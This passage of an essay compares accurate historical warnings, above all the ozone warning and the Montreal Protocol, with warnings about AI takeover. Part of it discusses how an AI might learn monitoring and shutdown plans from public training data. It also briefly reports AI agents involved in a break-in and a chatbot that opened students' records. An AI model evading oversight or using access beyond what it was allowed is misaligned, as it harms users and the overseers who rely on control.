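Malo and Demosthenes warned accurately and their countries still lost, but some warnings lead to a successful defence. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that a widely used family of chemicals could damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to cut production of these chemicals. By 2017 they had phased out 99 per cent of the substances it controlled, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*.

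### The ozone warning

The chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled the contents of spray cans. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the ozone layer before they break apart and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules, because each reaction leaves it free to start another. Researchers linked ozone loss to skin cancer in 1971, but by 1974 nobody had observed any damage to the ozone layer.

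Many Americans acted on the theory alone. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and that in 1978 the government banned CFCs from all but essential sprays. Manufacturers resisted, and an executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". Andersen and colleagues, some of whom helped to run the ozone treaty, report that a trade magazine suggested Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents.

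Then the evidence seemed to weaken. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that scientific reviews in 1982 and 1983 lowered the expected ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent. DuPont stopped funding research on alternatives. American negotiators said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. A reasonable observer at that point could have called the warning a false alarm.

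In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. Scientists at several research stations had recorded a loss of roughly 20 per cent in 1981, but none of them published the result that year or checked it with other stations. Molina and Rowland had correctly identified the source of the danger, but scientists had expected a slow decline and did not foresee a hole that opened every spring.

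Two years later, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, stresses how easily members could tighten the treaty. A two-thirds vote could speed up the cuts, and the new timetable then bound every member without another round of ratification. Members soon replaced the 50% cut for rich countries with a complete phase-out by 1996.

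Every country has now ratified the protocol, according to the UN's environment agency (UNEP 2017). The World Meteorological Organization ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO 2026). The size of the hole varies from year to year, but according to Resources' *The successful international response to stratospheric ozone depletion*, ozone should return to roughly its earlier level by the middle of the century.

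### What helped besides the warning

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. In the mid-1970s DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, and the United States used almost half of all CFCs, so a few decisions could make a large difference.

DeSombre shows that CFCs had no good substitutes when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, although people often say they did. DuPont had found candidates by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive to sell while CFCs remained legal. It resumed its research only in 1986, when international rules looked likely, and companies announced the first competitively priced substitutes in 1988. The treaty guaranteed a market for substitutes. DuPont also had a financial reason to support the treaty, because CFCs had become barely profitable, whereas the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and have fewer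 competitors.

America's early ban also created a business lobby for a treaty. American producers initially lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, as European companies went on selling CFCs for aerosols. But because the American companies already faced strict rules at home, and expected stricter ones, they had good reason to want the same rules for their rivals.

The US government also expected to gain even if no other country helped. Its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion, or $1,373 billion if no other country cut CFCs. These benefits include a dollar value for preventing cancer deaths as late as 2165, so they depend heavily on the EPA's assumptions. But even one-sixtieth of the estimated benefit from acting alone would have exceeded the cost. Cutting CFCs was the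 United States' best choice whatever other countries did, so it was in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.

Acting alone would not have saved the ozone layer, however, as the EPA's projections show.

| Policy | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| The United States acts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The protocol combined a penalty with a reward to get other countries to join. Members could trade the controlled chemicals only with other members, so a country that stayed out risked losing its supply. The economist Scott Barrett, interviewed in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, considers such limits on free riding one of the treaty's main lessons. But the trade ban did not persuade China and India, which could make their own CFCs. China joined after rich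 countries agreed in 1990 to pay for poorer countries' switch to other chemicals, and India followed in 1992. By early 1999 rich countries had contributed more than $847 million.

The fund also created a perverse incentive. China once applied for money to convert a factory making halons, another group of ozone-destroying chemicals, while it was building new halon factories. The fund's committee closed that loophole.

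Finally, governments could act slowly and still succeed. Thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty, and some CFCs stay in the air for a century or more. The delay will have caused additional cancers, but the ozone layer repairs itself as chlorine levels fall.

Sunstein thinks costs and benefits explain most of the American government's behaviour. He compares the ozone treaty with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The Senate approved the ozone treaty unanimously but opposed Kyoto's terms by 95 votes to 0, because Kyoto looked expensive and seemed to offer Americans little in return. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objects that the two problems are too different to compare this way and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable.

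The role of public pressure is also disputed. Dialogue Earth points out that newspapers in four major countries published very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985, when governments were forming much of their policy. The consumer revolt against aerosols came earlier, so public alarm explains the American ban better than it explains the treaty.

### The historical cases side by side

The table gives the failure that best explains each defeat and the main alternative explanation. It includes three defeats that need only a line each: Pontiac's war against the British around the Great Lakes, the Shawnee leader Tecumseh's attempt to unite Native nations against American expansion, and the Maratha states' war with the British East India Company.

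| Case | Best explanation | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1941 | Perception: Stalin did not believe the attack was imminent | Capacity: the army was not ready for war even if alerted |
| Qin's six rivals, to 221 BC | Coordination: they fought separately and attacked one another | Perception: they underestimated Qin's ambition |
| Miantonomi, early 1640s | Coordination: a neighbouring sachem feared him more than the English | Capacity: the attack might have failed anyway |
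| Pontiac, 1763–66 | Capacity: his allies took eight forts but ran short of gunpowder | Coordination: nations made peace separately |
| Tecumseh, 1811–13 | Coordination: many southern nations refused to join | Capacity: Americans far outnumbered his allies |
| Marathas, 1803–05 | Coordination: one leading chief stayed out until others had lost | Capacity: the Company could borrow more to pay its troops |
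| Hawaii, 1837–98 | Capacity: it could not resist the United States | Coordination: the planters turned against the queen |
| Athens, 351–338 BC | Timing: it allied with Thebes only at the last moment | Capacity: it could not afford a long war in the north |
| Poland–Lithuania, 1788–95 | Timing: Russia's army was free before the reforms took effect | Capacity: its army was too small to beat Russia |

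Capacity is either the best explanation or its main rival in eight of the nine cases. A sceptic could therefore say that most of these societies lost simply because they were weaker, and that better coordination or an earlier start would only have delayed defeat.

Weaker states did not always lose. Ethiopia bought modern rifles, united most of its regional rulers and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, though Italy was one of the weaker colonial powers. Siam stayed independent by reforming its government and giving up outlying territory, but also because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies.

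### Why these cases can mislead

We cannot use the nine defeats to estimate how often accurate warnings fail, because choosing only cases where the warning proved right and the defence failed guarantees a failure rate of 100 per cent. Even a search that includes successes may find too few of them if historians write about failures more often. Suppose 60 of 100 accurate warnings lead to a successful defence. If historians write about 36 of the 40 failures but only 12 of the 60 successes, readers will conclude that defences fail three-quarters of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

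Successful warnings are easy to overlook because the disaster never happens. In the early 1970s, scientists warned that large fleets of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. The United States dropped its plans to build them, and Andersen and colleagues partly credit the warnings. But the aircraft were also expensive and noisy, so it is hard to say whether the plans would have been dropped without the warnings.

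People forget false alarms too. This doesn't change how often accurate warnings fail, but it does affect how seriously to take a new warning. Miantonomi and Demosthenes are memorable partly because events seemed to bear them out, while few people remember advisers who predicted conquests that never came. The historical cases therefore show what can happen if a warning about AI takeover is right, but they give no reason to think that it is right. Some informed people doubt it. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, for example, Archer (2026) rejects the idea of rebellious AI while accepting that AI systems pose risks.

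Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. The fullest account of Miantonomi's speech and the story of Malo's most specific prophecy both date from long after the event. The definition of an accurate warning makes this worse because it doesn't require a date. "A stronger country will take our land" can come true after 5 years or 60, and until then nobody can show that it is wrong. Undated forecasts of AI takeover have the same weakness.

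Historians can also disagree about which failure caused a defeat. A useful test is to imagine what would have happened if the missing element had been present, but two careful people may reach different answers, as Cawkwell and Brunt did about Olynthus. If several historians classified each case independently, readers could at least use their rate of agreement to judge how far to trust the classifications.

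A fair sample would need to start with warnings rather than defeats. Researchers could choose a period and region and collect every warning of conquest they found in letters, petitions and official reports written before anyone knew the outcome. They would include false warnings and decide in advance what counted as a successful defence. People who did not know the outcomes would then judge how clear each warning was.

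To judge whether warnings help, researchers would also need to look at societies that faced similar threats without a warning. If 30 per cent of warned societies survived but only 10 per cent of the others did, most warnings would have failed, yet warned societies would have survived three times as often. Even this comparison could mislead, because large and obvious threats probably attract more warnings. Warned societies might then do worse simply because they faced stronger enemies.

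### How AI takeover differs from conquest

The most important difference is that people build AI. Qin's rivals had no say in how many soldiers Qin trained, but the companies that train advanced AI can stop, and governments can order them to. People also start with nearly all the power, since they own the chips, supply the electricity and decide what a system may do. So the record of small states facing empires is too pessimistic a guide to what people could do today.

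People can also study an AI system in ways that no threatened state could study an invader. Demosthenes had to guess what Philip wanted, whereas investigators read thousands of the messages that OpenAI's agents had exchanged before and during the Hugging Face break-in.

Other differences make AI harder to stop. In a conquest, the people who need to act are usually the ones who expect to lose. With AI, the companies and governments that would need to stop development expect to gain wealth or power by continuing. They resemble the Hawaiian planters, whose interests no longer matched the kingdom's, more than the chiefs. DuPont also profited from the danger it created, but it changed sides when it expected to profit more from the alternative.

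An AI system may also learn from its opponents' plans. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, notes that AI systems work out how to reach goals without being told, which makes their actions hard to predict. Developers train models partly on public text, which can include plans to monitor them and shut them down. Human enemies can discover plans too, as when an informer revealed Miantonomi's, but CFCs could not adapt to evade a treaty. Developers could keep some tests and emergency measures secret, but not all of them, because outsiders need to check that the measures work and rival countries need to know what they are agreeing to.

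Finally, a failure to prevent AI takeover may leave nobody able to learn from it. Napoleon's enemies lost repeatedly before they succeeded, and other countries could study Poland's mistakes. AI takeover would allow no second attempt, and in the worst case nobody would survive it. Humanity's past survival is also weak evidence of safety here, because people can only look back on disasters that left somebody alive.

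People's advantages are greatest now, while they still control the hardware and AI systems still depend on people. If people came to depend on AI for essential services, their position would be closer to Hawaii's in 1891.

The ozone treaty is a closer precedent for AI than any of the conquests because in both cases the danger comes from products that companies make and sell. But several things that helped the treaty are missing or uncertain for AI.

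| Condition | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few chemical companies | A few leading developers and chipmakers, but many people could copy a finished model |
| Substitutes | New chemicals that promised higher profits | Weaker or more specialised AI, which offers a smaller prize |
| Value of acting alone | Large for the United States | Disputed, and dependent on what rivals do |
| Reasons to join | A trade ban and a fund | Possibly access to chips and a share of AI's benefits, but countries have agreed on neither |
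| Incomplete compliance | Less damage than without a treaty | Perhaps no protection, if one violator builds a dangerous model |
| Delay | More harm, but the response still worked | Could end the chance to respond |

The last two rows matter most. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, survived a large black market. DeSombre reports that in some American ports in the 1990s, smuggled CFCs were second in value only to narcotics. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total chlorine that reaches it, so a treaty that most people obey still prevents most of the harm. An AI agreement might fail completely after one violation that nobody notices in time, so it would need much better inspection. Its members also could not count on being able to tighten weak rules later, as the Montreal Protocol's members did.

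Warnings may still change how countries see their interests. Roussel and colleagues expect this, and cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But agreeing with a pollster is even easier than choosing a different deodorant was for shoppers in 1975, and it doesn't show how much people would give up for restraint.

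### Does this history encourage fatalism?

Telling people that accurate warnings often fail might persuade them that nothing will work, which is a serious objection when success depends on trust. In the six-state example, each state must be more than two-thirds sure that the others will join. Gloomy stories about past alliances might lower each state's confidence from 70 to 60 per cent. All six would then stay out, and the invader would win because they had expected it to. Han Fei reasoned somewhat like this when he gave up on an alliance against Qin.

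The same could happen with AI. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, writes that no company or country can risk stopping first, so a pause is unlikely. If enough executives and officials believe this, each has less reason to wait for the others. Claims that superintelligence is inevitable can also be self-serving. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who call superintelligence inevitable and present themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

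August, an AI auditor, is pessimistic about a pause and so proposes practical measures instead. August describes a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but had begun opening students' personal records. Engineers fixed the fault, but nobody kept an official record of it. August wants governments to register advanced models before release, set legal deadlines for reporting incidents, and require independent audits that cover testing as well as finished products. None of these measures would require a company to slow down, so they don't depend on companies trusting each other to do so.

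Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, doubts that admitting the danger calms people, but anxious people don't always resign themselves to it. American consumers acted in the 1970s, when they feared skin cancer and could reduce the danger by buying different products. Fatalism seems more likely when people hear about a danger and can do nothing useful about it. A warning about AI should therefore come with specific tasks, such as supporting a bill on incident reporting or helping a hospital prepare to work without its AI systems.

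Knowing why defences failed also helps people choose where to direct their effort. Campaigners who think warnings are enough may respond to every setback with a louder warning, but those who know that the six states already believe the warning can try to make joining the alliance less risky. A subsidy like the one Britain paid Napoleon's enemies could allow the six to form their alliance even if their confidence in one another stayed at 60 per cent.
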